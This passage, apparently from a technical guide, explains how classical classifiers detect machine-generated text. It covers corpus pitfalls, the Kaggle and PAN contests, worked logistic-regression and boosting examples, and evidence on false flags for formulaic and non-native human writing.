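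A novel from 1870 differs from a modern model's fiction in vocabulary and subject, so a classifier could separate the two by period. Similarly, if the human essays are about the electoral college and the machine essays are about traffic, a classifier can separate them by the word "electoral" alone. The remedy is to have models write about the same subjects as the people. PAN's organisers had GPT-4o reduce each human text to bullet points and, for the essays, note the point of view, tense and any quirks of style. Fourteen models then wrote new texts from these summaries, including continuations of the novels in the original author's style. One flaw in this method was that the novels were almost certainly in the models' training data. OpenAI's o1-mini copied two paragraphs of Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* before continuing with new text, so human prose was labelled as machine-written.

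Both sets also need the same spread of lengths. Suppose the human essays average 400 words with a standard deviation of 100, and the machine essays average 300 with a standard deviation of 50. If lengths are roughly normal, a rule that labels every essay under 350 words machine-generated will correctly classify about 69% of the human essays and 84% of the machine ones, regardless of content. Features that vary with length, such as the type-token ratio, also give the classifier information about length, but less visibly. PAN's organisers cut their novels into chunks of 500 to 700 words. If a developer cuts the human texts mid-sentence while every machine text ends with a conclusion, the classifier can separate the classes by the final punctuation mark. Cutting both sets at the end of a sentence, near the same length, avoids this.

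Chatbots often add a title, headings or bold type, and sometimes an opening line such as "Here is your essay". Archives of student work may contain double spaces or placeholders where someone removed a name. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) note in *StylOch at PAN*, drawing on earlier work, that whitespace tokens can pick up human slips, but also traces of how a model or a researcher processed the text. A classifier that relies on such marks scores well on texts from the same sources, but does worse on texts from elsewhere or after a student deletes the heading.

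*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) gives an example from a different PAN task, distinguishing human solutions to problems from machine ones. All the training solutions were mathematical. One of the strongest features was the presence of the heading "Final Answer", a habit of DeepSeek-R1. The heading's rate was 93.6% in the training data and zero in the test data, 84% of which came from other subjects such as business and finance. Condrey removed five features of this sort and added seven measures of vocabulary, but the F1 of the resulting boosted trees still fell from 0.886 on validation texts to 0.690 on the test. The vocabulary measures had raised the validation score by 0.172 and the test score by 0.009, so a developer choosing features by validation score would have overestimated their benefit about twentyfold.

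Whether a test can reveal any of this depends on how the developer divides the corpus. Suppose the corpus has a hundred essays for each of seven assignments. A random 80/20 split puts about 80 essays from every assignment into the training set and 20 into the test set, so the score only measures performance on familiar assignments. To measure performance on unfamiliar ones, the developer trains on six assignments, tests on the seventh, and repeats this until each assignment has been the test set. Texts from the same source also need to stay together. Ten chunks of one novel share names, places and an author's habits, so they belong on one side of the split, along with any machine texts generated from them. If a human chunk is in the training set and its machine counterpart is in the test set, their shared plot words can push the classifier towards labelling the machine text "human", so a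 careless split can lower a score as well as raise it.

Duplicates cause the same trouble on a smaller scale, since a classifier can label a test text correctly just because that text was also in its training data. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) warns entrants that some texts will appear twice if they reuse the previous year's data. The problem is larger when merging public collections, because many of them borrow from one another.

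Preprocessing can also leak information about the test texts into the classifier. The mean and standard deviation used to standardise each feature, the document frequencies in TF-IDF and the choice of which n-grams to keep should all come from the training texts alone. PAN requires systems to handle each test text independently of the others. A teacher checking one pasted essay has to do the same, because there is no test collection to average over.

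Finally, the developer needs three separate sets of texts for fitting the classifier, choosing features and settings (validation), and final testing. Each decision the developer makes after seeing a score fits the detector a little more closely to the texts used to compute that score. This effect can become large, as it did in one contest with thousands of entrants.

### The Kaggle contest of 2023–24

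Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data-science competitions, ran "LLM - Detect AI Generated Text" from autumn 2023 to January 2024. Entrants had to distinguish essays by middle and high school students from essays by language models. More than 5,000 people competed for $110,000 in prizes, according to The Learning Agency's *How Keystrokes Could Curb ChatGPT Plagiarism*, an account from the organisers' side. Kaggle ranked the entries by AUC.

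*Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026), which reuses the data, describes how the organisers produced the machine essays. Several models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0, wrote them from prompts that each included three randomly chosen student essays as examples. The organisers set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, between 1.0 and 1.6, so the word choices were at least as varied as the model's own probabilities implied. They then removed near-copies (texts whose cosine similarity exceeded 85%) and implausible outputs, normalised the formatting, and matched the statistics of the remaining texts to those of the student essays. About one in ten machine essays remained after this process.

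The organisers supplied only 1,378 training essays, on two assignments (car-free cities and the electoral college). Models had written only three of these essays. The organisers later released the full collection as AIDE, which has 10,000 essays on seven assignments, according to The Learning Agency's *Datasets*.

Three examples are too few to estimate the style of machine essays, so entrants made and shared their own training data. The entrant thedrcat (2023) said the contest had no proper training set and shared *daigt proper train dataset*, updated on 2 November. It combined essays that other entrants had generated with ChatGPT, Llama 70B and Falcon 180B, thedrcat's own generated essays, the official file, and PERSUADE, a public corpus of student writing from grades 6 to 12. *LLM*, by the entrant carlmcbrideellis, contains 14,247 human and 3,004 machine texts on seven assignments. These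 collections went through fewer checks than the organisers' own, and each new generator and prompt brought differences that the hidden test essays might not share.

During such a contest, Kaggle scores entries on one part of the hidden test set and shows the results on a public leaderboard. The final ranking uses the other part. Lizhecheng02, in *Kaggle-LLM-Detect_AI_Generated_Text*, describes an entry built on TF-IDF weights of sequences of three to five tokens. Two fast word-based models (naive Bayes and a linear classifier) and two tree-based models scored each essay, and the entry averaged their scores. One of Lizhecheng02's two chosen versions fell from an AUC of 0.970 on the public leaderboard to 0.907 in the final ranking, and the other fell from 0.966 to 0.908. The first version's chance of ranking a machine essay below a human one rose from 3% to 9.3%.

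After the deadline, Lizhecheng02 tried a blend with more weight on boosted trees, which scored 0.969 on the public essays and 0.929 on the final ones. The two blends were 0.001 apart on the public leaderboard, in the opposite order from their final scores. The gap between public and final scores may come partly from weeks of adjusting blends to the public essays and partly from differences between the home-made training data and the real test data. The published scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

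Such drops in score were common. A sample of the final standings in CLIST's *LLM* (2024), a contest-results page, has a column that appears to give the change from the public to the final score. By that column, the 130th entry lost 0.059, the 1,620th lost 0.073, and the eighth lost only 0.006. The eighth-place entry seems to have climbed 1,023 places as others dropped. Lizhecheng02's entry also lost score but still came 121st and won a silver medal.

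The winners used neural detectors. Their code, published as *llm-detect-ai*, fine-tunes large language models to classify essays and also uses the smaller pretrained model DeBERTa. They put much of their effort into training data as well, training at least nine open models, from GPT-2 to a 13-billion-parameter Llama, to continue student essays from PERSUADE and using the output as machine examples. Because these models were tuned on student writing rather than raters' preferences, their essays probably show little of the polished style that instruction tuning produces, so a detector trained on them has to rely on other features.

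The Learning Agency puts the best models' accuracy at around 99%. Kaggle ranked entries by AUC, so this figure is probably an AUC rather than the share of texts classified correctly. Many competitors told the organisers they expected the markers they relied on, such as unusual vocabulary, to stop working within a few years.

### Logistic regression, with one text scored by hand

Once the corpus is ready, fitting is the quick part. Logistic regression adds up evidence. It multiplies each standardised feature z by a weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and turns the sum s into a probability:

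s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here p is the estimated probability that the text is machine-generated. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and larger sums push p towards 1.

Suppose a developer has fitted such a model on three features, with b = −0.4, and wants to score a new essay. The numbers below are invented.

| Feature | This essay | Training mean | Training SD | z | Weight | Weight × z |
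|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD of sentence length (words) | 5.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | +0.90 |
| Nominalisations per 1,000 words | 24 | 18 | 5 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.32 |
| First-person pronouns per 1,000 words | 14 | 20 | 12 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.30 |

The products add up to 2.52, so s is 2.12 and p is 1 / (1 + e⁻²·¹²), or 0.89. The last column shows that nominalisations contributed more than the other two features together. If the essay had used them at the average rate, s would have been 0.80 and p only 0.69. The nominalisation weight of 1.1 means that raising the rate by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of machine origin by e¹·¹, or about 3, if the other features stay the same.

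Fitting chooses the weights that minimise the log loss, which is −ln p for a machine-generated training text and −ln(1 − p) for a human one. For this essay the loss would be 0.11 if a model wrote it and 2.23 if a student did. Fitting starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly moves each one by a small amount proportional to −(p − y)z, where y is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one. If a student wrote the essay, p − y is 0.89, so the nominalisation weight goes down and the weight on sentence-length spread goes up towards zero. Developers usually add a penalty on the squared weights, which prevents a huge weight on a rare word that happened to appear in three machine essays.

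Logistic regression suits small corpora, and a teacher can understand how it works. Its main limitation is that each feature contributes separately, so it cannot express a rule such as "sentences of similar length are suspicious, but only in an essay with few pronouns" unless the developer adds a feature for that combination. Individual weights are also hard to interpret on their own when features overlap. Word entropy and the type-token ratio measure nearly the same thing, so the fit may give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight.

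### Support vector machines and trees

A linear support vector machine computes the same kind of sum, but chooses the weights differently. It codes machine texts as y = +1 and human texts as y = −1, and minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y·s)

A machine text with s = 1.7 has a loss of 0, one with s = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and one on the wrong side of the boundary, with s = −0.5, has a loss of 1.5. Keeping ‖w‖ small makes the empty band between the classes wide, and the constant C sets how much error the developer accepts in exchange for a wider band. Deleting the correctly classified texts well outside the band would not move the boundary, whereas in logistic regression every text has some influence on it.

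The method works well with the thousands of sparse features that TF-IDF produces, and it fits in seconds. PAN's strongest baseline in 2025 was a linear support vector machine trained on the top 1,000 TF-IDF sequences of one to four words. The score s is a distance from the boundary, not a probability, so developers often convert it to one with a one-variable logistic regression, a step known as Platt scaling. A kernel replaces plain products with a measure of similarity between texts, which allows a curved boundary but makes the model harder to interpret.

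A decision tree splits texts with yes-or-no tests on one feature at a time. Suppose it splits 50 human and 50 machine essays by whether the standard deviation of sentence length is below 6, and 40 machine and 10 human essays fall below that cut-off. The usual measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is 2q(1 − q), where q is the machine share. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.32 in both new groups. The algorithm tries every feature and cut-off, picks the split that lowers impurity most, and repeats within each group. A single deep tree memorises its training texts.

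A random forest therefore grows many trees, typically hundreds, each on a random resample of the texts, and lets each tree consider only a random subset of the features at every question. The trees make different mistakes, and a vote cancels many of them. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the texts, so the developer can test that tree on them without setting aside separate test data. This test is strictly in-domain, because the omitted texts come from the same assignments and generators as the rest. Forests need little tuning and no standardised features, and they pick up feature combinations that logistic regression misses.

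Boosting also combines many trees but grows them in sequence, so that each one corrects the combined score of those before it. At the start, every text has s = 0 and p = 0.5. Suppose the first tree puts ten texts in one leaf (a final group), and eight of them are machine-generated. The errors y − p are +0.5 for those eight and −0.5 for the other two, for a total of 3. Dividing this by the sum of p(1 − p), which is 2.5, gives a correction of 1.2. The algorithm multiplies the correction by a learning rate of, say, 0.1, so all ten texts move to s = 0.12 and p = 0.53. The next tree fits the remaining errors, and the process repeats for hundreds of rounds. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular implementations.

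Boosted trees are often the most accurate choice when a developer has thousands of features and plenty of texts. They also readily pick up accidental differences in how the texts were collected. If a stray space or a difference in length separates the classes better than style does, the first trees will split on it.

Developers can also combine classifiers. In *Team SINAI-INTA at PAN 2025*, Jimeno-Gonzalez, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest, XGBoost and a linear support vector machine on 19 stylistic features and TF-IDF weights, then trained a logistic regression to combine their outputs.

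### The PAN results

PAN's 2025 contest is a demanding test of these methods because the organisers, not the developers, collected the texts. The training set had 9,101 human and 14,606 machine texts. The final test set had the same kinds of writing, but it also included texts from OpenAI's o1, which had produced none of the training texts, and machine texts written under instructions meant to hide their origin. A partner contest, ELOQUENT, supplied another 22 human texts and their machine counterparts. Entrants submitted software and never saw the test texts.

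The ranking score is the mean of five measures: AUC, F1, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, a form of accuracy that allows a detector to abstain, and one minus the mean squared error of the probabilities. The organisers computed this score for each part of the test set and then averaged the results, which gives small parts a lot of influence. One part contains 27 human texts, so a single false flag there moves its false-positive rate by almost four percentage points.

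| System | Kind of detector | Validation mean | Final test mean | False-positive rate | Missed machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macko (winner) | Neural: fine-tuned Qwen3-14B | – | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| PAN baseline | Classical: linear SVM on TF-IDF | 0.978 | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Jimeno-Gonzalez and colleagues | Classical: stacked trees and SVM | 0.983 | 0.901 | 2.9% | 16.2% |
| StylOch | Classical: boosted trees | 0.976 | 0.897 | 12.4% | 15.0% |
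| PAN baseline | Likelihood-based: Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

The three classical systems scored within 0.007 of one another on the validation texts, and the one that led there finished behind the plain baseline in the final test. On average, the three lost about seven points from validation to test. Binoculars, which compares how two language models score a text and used the validation texts only to set its threshold, lost about one point but still finished last of the five detectors. The mean score is not enough for a school to choose among the classical systems, because only one of the five measures, the variant of F1, counts false accusations more heavily than missed machine texts. The stacked system of Jimeno-Gonzalez and colleagues wrongly flagged 2.9% of human texts, while the baseline that beat it wrongly flagged 10.6%.

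The team's paper reports a final test mean of 0.838 and 17th place. The organisers had made an error in scoring the ELOQUENT texts, and the corrected leaderboard puts the team 13th with 0.901. When comparing 2025 results, it helps to check which version of the scores a paper uses.

StylOch tests whether a classical detector improves with more data. Ochab and colleagues gathered 563,571 texts from PAN and six other public collections, with 348 labels for the models behind them. Their 4,594 features were the frequencies of word sequences (reduced to dictionary forms and stripped of names), sequences of part-of-speech tags, pairs of grammatically linked words, and grammatical endings. An alternative set of 195 hand-picked features consistently scored lower. Going from 100 small trees to 1,500 bigger ones raised the mean score on unobfuscated test texts from 0.885 to 0.917, and averaging ten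 of the larger classifiers raised it to 0.921. The baseline, which used 1,000 features and only PAN's texts, scored higher on the same test texts, at 0.940.

One likely reason is the make-up of the training data. Only about 4% of it was PAN's own texts. More than half came from a single collection of reviews, news, stories and abstracts by GPT-3.5 and older models, so the trees learned largely from generators and genres that the test did not contain. The experiment did not test this effect separately, and the two systems also differ in features and classifier. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a large set of borrowed texts can replace a small matched corpus.

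Eight of the 24 teams equalled or beat the baseline, by the organisers' count, and one of those eight matched it exactly on every measure. By contrast, most of the 25 English entries in *GenAI Content Detection Task 2* (2024), a contest on student essays, beat its n-gram baseline, and most of them used neural models. The gap between classical and neural detectors evidently depends on the corpus and on how good the baseline is.

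The ELOQUENT texts show how detectors can fail on human writing outside the training genres. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 15% of the 22 human texts as machine-generated. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this entirely to two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and a 2025 introduction to language models, the only text in the set dated after ChatGPT's release. But two of 22 texts can account for at most 9%, even if every detector flagged both, so they cannot be the full explanation. At least one entry flagged every human text in the contest, which explains part of the remainder.

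PAN again announced that its 2026 edition would include new models and unknown disguises within the same kinds of writing. Condrey's entry placed seventh, with a mean of 0.887. It was partly neural, combining a fine-tuned DeBERTa with a support vector machine on n-grams and LightGBM on 44 features chosen to avoid any reference to a particular model or genre. Its headline score was 0.891 on the 2026 test set, compared with 0.979 for the same configuration on the 2025 one. The change in test texts thus lowered its score by more than the differences between most of the 2025 entries.

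### Two detectors, one Kaggle corpus

Outside the contests, developers usually test on a random slice of their own corpus, and scores in the nineties are common. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays with Lexical Stylometric Features using Machine Learning*, Sumbula, Sulaiman and Ariffin used 100 essays by undergraduates and 100 machine essays written in the manner of undergraduates. Logistic regression, a decision tree and a support vector machine correctly identified 85–90% of the machine essays and 90–100% of the human ones. If a fifth of the essays served as the test set, it had 20 of each kind, and one essay changes a figure by five points. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%. They present the result as a baseline and say they did not test new prompts or models.

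Two larger results look more solid. *stylometric-ai-detector*, by dinisds, is a random forest with 96.03% accuracy. It uses eight features: the numbers of characters, words, sentences, punctuation marks, words in capitals and words with a capital first letter, plus average word length and average sentence length. *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features* (Aityan, Claster and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% for NEULIF, which uses 68 features covering readability, grammar, lexical diversity and cohesion.

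The forest on eight counts and NEULIF both used a Kaggle collection called "AI vs Human Text". The forest used all 487,235 texts, with a random fifth for testing. NEULIF used a random sample of 20,000, half human and half machine, with a tenth for testing. Kaggle also hosted the contest, but the contest's 10,000 essays are a different collection, so neither score measures performance on them.

The 97% score comes from a small convolutional neural network that takes the 68 features as input instead of raw text, so it isn't a neural detector in the usual sense. NEULIF's random forest scored about 95%. The NEULIF paper mostly describes this forest as using the same 68 features, but in one place describes it as using a TF-IDF matrix.

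The forest's AUC and log loss cannot be compared with the network's, because the researchers evidently computed them from the forest's yes-or-no labels instead of its scores. This probably understates the forest's AUC, which the paper gives as 0.956, against 0.995 for the network. The 0.956 is exactly the average of the forest's accuracy on human texts and on machine texts, and its reported log loss of 1.6039 is exactly what 89 errors in 2,000 produce when software treats every answer as certain.

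Comparing the accuracy of dinisds and NEULIF requires adjusting for the share of human texts in their test sets. About 63% of the texts in the dinisds test set were human, and its forest recognised 98% of those but only 92% of the machine texts, so its accuracy on an evenly mixed test would be about 95%. On such a mix, NEULIF's forest reached 95.6% and its network 96.7%. Sixty further features, which involve parsing grammar and cohesion, therefore add between half a point and two points of accuracy on this corpus.

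Six of the eight counts are totals that grow with the length of a text, and none of them measures vocabulary or grammar. A forest that does so well with them may be using real habits, such as how models punctuate, but it may equally be using differences in length, titles or capitals that arose when the corpus was made. Both tests split the texts at random, so the training and test sets probably shared assignments and generators, and either kind of difference would have raised the score. Aityan and colleagues say that their results are in-domain only, and dinisds warns that the model may not generalise to other domains.

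An in-domain score does have a legitimate use in standardised tests with fixed questions, where new essays should resemble the corpus.

A few quick checks can show how much of a high score comes from accidental differences between the human and machine texts. The simplest is to refit the classifier on word count alone. If that gets most of the way to 96%, the corpus needs fixing before anyone adds features. Next, the developer can cut all texts to a common length, remove titles and repeat the test. Last, the developer can hold out whole assignments and whole generators and measure how far the score drops.

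## Essays and other formulaic human writing

A classical classifier learns only how the human and machine texts in its training data differ, so it will flag any person whose prose looks more like the machine texts. This is uncommon because most people write irregularly enough, but formulaic writing is less irregular. For example, the introduction of a five-paragraph essay ends with a thesis, the next three paragraphs each give one reason with an example, and the conclusion restates the thesis. Abstracts, lab reports and treaties, like the Maastricht extract in the PAN contest, follow their own conventions.

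*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates three tasks that people often merge: judging how machine-like a text is, working out what process produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A classifier trained on style does only the first, and its score for a formulaic essay is very weak evidence of how the essay was produced.

### When the evidence fits both origins

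Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the standard deviation of sentence length within an essay averages 5 words for machine essays, 8 for loosely written human essays and 5.3 for students' five-paragraph essays. Suppose also that this measure varies between essays with a standard deviation of 2 words in the machine and five-paragraph groups and 3 in the loose human group. If it is normally distributed in each group, an essay that measures exactly 5 has a probability density of 0.199 among machine essays, 0.197 among five-paragraph essays and 0.081 among loose human essays.

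The likelihood ratio, the density among machine essays divided by the density among human ones, is 2.5 against the loose essays and 1.01 against the five-paragraph essays. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds that an essay is machine-written unchanged.

The gap widens as the classifier adds features. With ten independent features of this kind, the ratios multiply to about 8,600 against the loose essays and about 1.1 against the five-paragraph ones. Real features overlap, so 8,600 overstates how certain a classifier should be. But a classifier that uses the loose essays for comparison would still be very confident about a five-paragraph essay that gives almost no evidence either way.

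| Human essays used for comparison | Likelihood ratio | Probability of machine origin, if half of all essays are machine-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Loose essays only | 8,600 | 99.99% |
| 90% loose, 10% five-paragraph | 11 | 92% |
| Five-paragraph essays only | 1.1 | 53% |

Each row of the table uses the same essay and changes only the group of people who might have written it. Logistic regression trained on equal numbers of human and machine texts estimates the logarithm of the table's ratio for those texts. A developer who collected only loosely structured human essays will therefore get the result in the top row. A teacher who assigned a five-paragraph essay needs the result in the bottom row, because everyone in the class is supposed to write that way.

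As Smirnov (2026) explains in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, detectors that rely on predictability alone also ignore how often people write predictably, so predictable human prose looks machine-made to them. The best possible test would divide the probability of a text under machine authorship by its probability under human authorship. A plain perplexity score replaces the numerator with the probability under some reference model and drops the denominator.

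Smirnov compared how detectors score formal and informal human texts. A detector with no preference would give the formal text the more machine-like score half the time. Plain likelihood did so 68% of the time, and log-rank, which uses each token's position in the model's list of guesses, did so 91%. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which adjust for how predictable a passage ought to be, did so 45% and 33% of the time. A classical classifier that includes perplexity among its features can learn this adjustment from its human training texts, if they include formal ones.

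### What an average rate hides

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary human texts and 20% of formulaic ones, and that 10% of human texts are formulaic. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, and 20 of every 29 false flags fall on formulaic texts. In a class of 30 honest students who all write formulaic essays, the teacher should expect six false flags, but would expect only about one based on the published overall rate.

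The average false-flag rate can also understate the problem when the test set contains too little formulaic writing. A developer whose human test texts include none would measure 1%. Testing on well-known authors has much the same effect because their prose is distinctive. Reporting the rate separately for each kind of writing fixes this, but it requires enough texts of each kind. With only 20 formulaic texts, the developer should expect four false flags but could easily get two or six.

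### The TOEFL essays of 2023

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) made this problem widely known. The study tested seven publicly available detectors, most of them built on GPT-2, on two sets of human essays: 91 written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and taken from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones.

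Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, at an average rate of 61%, all seven would have flagged no more than about three of the same essays. Evidently they were responding to something the essays had in common. The 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which fits the idea that the detectors were penalising a limited range of vocabulary and phrasing.

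To test that explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average flag rate fell to 11.6%. As Schnell observes, the detectors were more likely to classify the essays as human after an AI had edited them. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to simplify the word choices in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the flag rate rose from 5% to 57%.

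The TOEFL half of this experiment is stronger evidence than the American half. ChatGPT had reworded the simplified American essays, so a flag on one of them is not clearly a mistake. The share of flagged TOEFL essays, by contrast, dropped after a model had reworded them. The subject and argument of each essay presumably stayed much the same, so the drop shows that word choice strongly affected these detectors' results.

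The comparison between the two groups of writers is weaker because they differed in age, assignment and schooling as well as in first language. An exam taker who has practised a template for a timed essay may write predictably in any language, and essays that circulate on a study forum may be more polished than the average candidate's. Liang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submissions predate ChatGPT. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035). This is modest evidence, and it does not show how many of those abstracts a detector would flag.

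They called the work a pilot study with small samples and warned that detectors built on newer models might behave differently. Liang (2026) reprints the study with the same main result in a Stanford dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, so the 61.3% figure still describes seven detectors from early 2023.

### Detectors trained on the right essays

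The main reply came from ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Hao objects that Liang and colleagues used a small dataset and that their finding encouraged calls to ban detectors. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) had tested for the same bias with their own detectors. According to *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025), the study used 10,000 essays by real test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, all on the same 50 GRE questions. Jiang and colleagues trained classical classifiers on GPT-2 perplexity and the linguistic features that ETS's automatic grader, e-rater, extracts.

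The best detector was nearly 100% accurate on essays held out from training, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The detector made so few errors that one group could not have had many more than another. ETS presents the study as guidance for building accurate and fair detectors.

These results are compatible with the 2023 study because the two groups tested different things. Liang and colleagues tested existing detectors on essays that the detectors' makers had probably not prepared for. Jiang and colleagues included thousands of GRE essays, some by non-native speakers, in their human-written training data. In terms of the table above, their classifier was trained on the same population of writers it was later tested on. According to Hao, this was possible because the questions are fixed, the time is limited, the range of answers is narrow and genuine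 responses are plentiful.

Zu and colleagues examined the errors in more detail, using 20 questions from an English proficiency test. Each question gave test takers ten minutes to write an opinion, with reasons, in at least 100 words. The 5,745 human essays came from test centres, so there was little doubt about who wrote them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 6,000 essays from 15 prompts per question, with word targets that matched the human essays. The researchers then added typing errors to an average of 3.5% of the words in the machine essays, so that clean spelling would not identify them.

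They then tested eight detectors on 1,000 human essays. Four were classical support vector machines that used ten e-rater features and perplexity. These wrongly flagged between 14 and 41 essays, depending on which machine essays they had been trained on. The other four were neural detectors, fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, and wrongly flagged between one and nine. The classical detectors' false-positive rates on these short, timed opinion essays by people taking an English test were therefore 1.4% to 4.1%, far below 61%.

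These figures are in-domain, since the test essays answered the same 20 questions as the training essays. Zu and colleagues leave the comparison of demographic groups to future work, so the average rates could hide a subgroup like the one in the invented example.

### Formulaic prose and second-language prose

Liang and colleagues compared native with non-native writers, and many readers came to treat the problem as one of language background. Non-native writing and formulaic writing overlap, but a learner's essay can be full of unusual errors that no model would make, and a native speaker can write a conventional one.

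Smirnov's experiments used neural detectors, mainly a fine-tuned version of the language model ELECTRA. At its default threshold, the ELECTRA detector flagged 70% of formal essays by native English-speaking students and 33.5% of New York Times articles. Exam essays by learners of English were much easier to tell from machine text, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. The median formal native essay received a machine score of 99.5%, compared with 10.5% for text generated at a high temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random.

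Smirnov also lightly corrected the grammar of non-native essays without changing their content. Their machine scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as when already fluent writing received the same kind of edit. The learners' errors had been making their essays look more human. This may also help explain the ETS results, because several e-rater features count grammar and usage errors, and a classifier with those features can treat a learner's mistakes as signs of a human writer.

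Other evidence still points to learners of English as a group at risk of being flagged. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, cites work by Stowe and colleagues (2026) in which 16 systems flagged their essays more often. Kirichenko suggests that part of any such gap may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes, such as a rigid assignment, an editor's rules or a required template, and these can affect any writer.

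Kirichenko tried to measure how the assignment affects Russian texts when the author stays the same. Four model services each wrote on 45 tasks, from both a neutral brief and a strict editorial one, with repeats, and Kirichenko scored the texts in four ways. The strict brief moved three scores towards "human" and the fourth, another language model's judgement, towards "machine", so a strict brief does not always make prose look more mechanical. The experiment gives little direct evidence about people, because in the human half of Kirichenko's collection the strictness of the rules could not be separated from genre. The most regulated texts were all scientific and the freest were all literary.

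Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, studied manuscripts by one second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. They treat such prose as a distinct register whose recurring phrases make it predictable. They built a simulated detector from five signs of predictability: low perplexity, low burstiness, formulaic language, consistent formality and low lexical diversity. The version that looked for a high frequency of these signs flagged 62% of the manuscripts, and the version that required at least three signs together flagged 38%. These rates cannot be applied to second-language writers in general, because they chose the author for having been flagged, and they do not claim that the simulation matches a commercial product. The study is more useful as a list of conventional habits that can occur together in legitimate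 academic prose.

### Easy texts and the wrong training genre

School essays are usually easier to read than scientific abstracts. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (Doughman, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) examined whether reading difficulty affects detection, using several detectors. One was a classical detector, a logistic regression on 14 features taken from a language model's predictions. Four features count how many tokens fall within the model's top 10 predictions, the top 100, the top 1,000 or beyond. The other ten record how probable each actual word was compared with the model's most probable word.

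This classifier, trained on scientific abstracts, had a macro F1 of 0.95 when tested on abstracts by ChatGPT, but 0.60 on student essays and ChatGPT essays. A second classifier with the same 14 features, trained on essays, scored 0.91 on essays. The features could separate the two kinds of essay fairly well, but the differences the first classifier had learned from abstracts were the wrong ones for essays.

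Doughman and colleagues conclude that detectors are especially likely to misclassify easy-to-read texts. Their breakdown by Flesch Reading Ease shows that this was mostly because the classifier trained on abstracts missed more machine essays as they became easier to read. It had trouble with human essays at every level of difficulty, so the false flags on human writing seem to have come from the change of genre from abstracts to essays.

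Other features of the writing also made large differences. When a version trained on a wider mixture of texts was tested on scientific abstracts, its F1 for human writing fell towards zero as sentences grew longer or the share of named entities rose. Results for extreme groups need careful interpretation, however. The group with the highest share of nouns contained only machine texts, so even a perfect classifier would have found no human writing in it.

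### Manuscripts before and after an editor

Groups of writers may differ in ways other than the one being studied. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. It uses 135,389 pairs of texts from 2018 to 2025, obtained from an English editing service, each consisting of a non-native speaker's text and the version returned by a native-speaking editor. A little over half were academic manuscripts, and more than a third were application essays and other admissions writing. The editing changed surface features fairly little. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, average sentence length fell from 24.4 words to 23.5, and the type-token ratio rose from 0.407 to 0.412.

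Park and colleagues tested 13 detectors, ten likelihood-based and three neural, so none was a classical classifier of the kind described earlier. On texts from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as human-written, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

| Detector | Kind | Original texts flagged | Edited texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Likelihood-based | 100.0% | 100.0% |
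| Log-likelihood | Likelihood-based | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood-based | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Likelihood-based | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Likelihood-based | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Neural | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Neural | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Neural | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 75.8% for RADAR and 21.9% for MAGE on original texts from the same years, so individual figures may be uncertain by several points.

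The extreme rates come largely from the thresholds. Park and colleagues used every detector off the shelf, converted its output to a scale from 0 to 1 with fixed formulas, and flagged anything above 0.5. They deliberately used the same threshold for every detector for consistency. For the log-likelihood detector, a score of 0.5 corresponds to an average log probability of −5 per token, which is a perplexity of e⁵, or about 148, if the logarithms are natural. The texts' average score of 0.98 corresponds to a perplexity of only about 20. A text needed about seven times that perplexity to pass as human, so this detector was bound to flag nearly everything.

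A rate near 0% needs the same caution. The study includes no machine-generated texts, so it cannot show what share of such texts Binoculars would have detected at that threshold.

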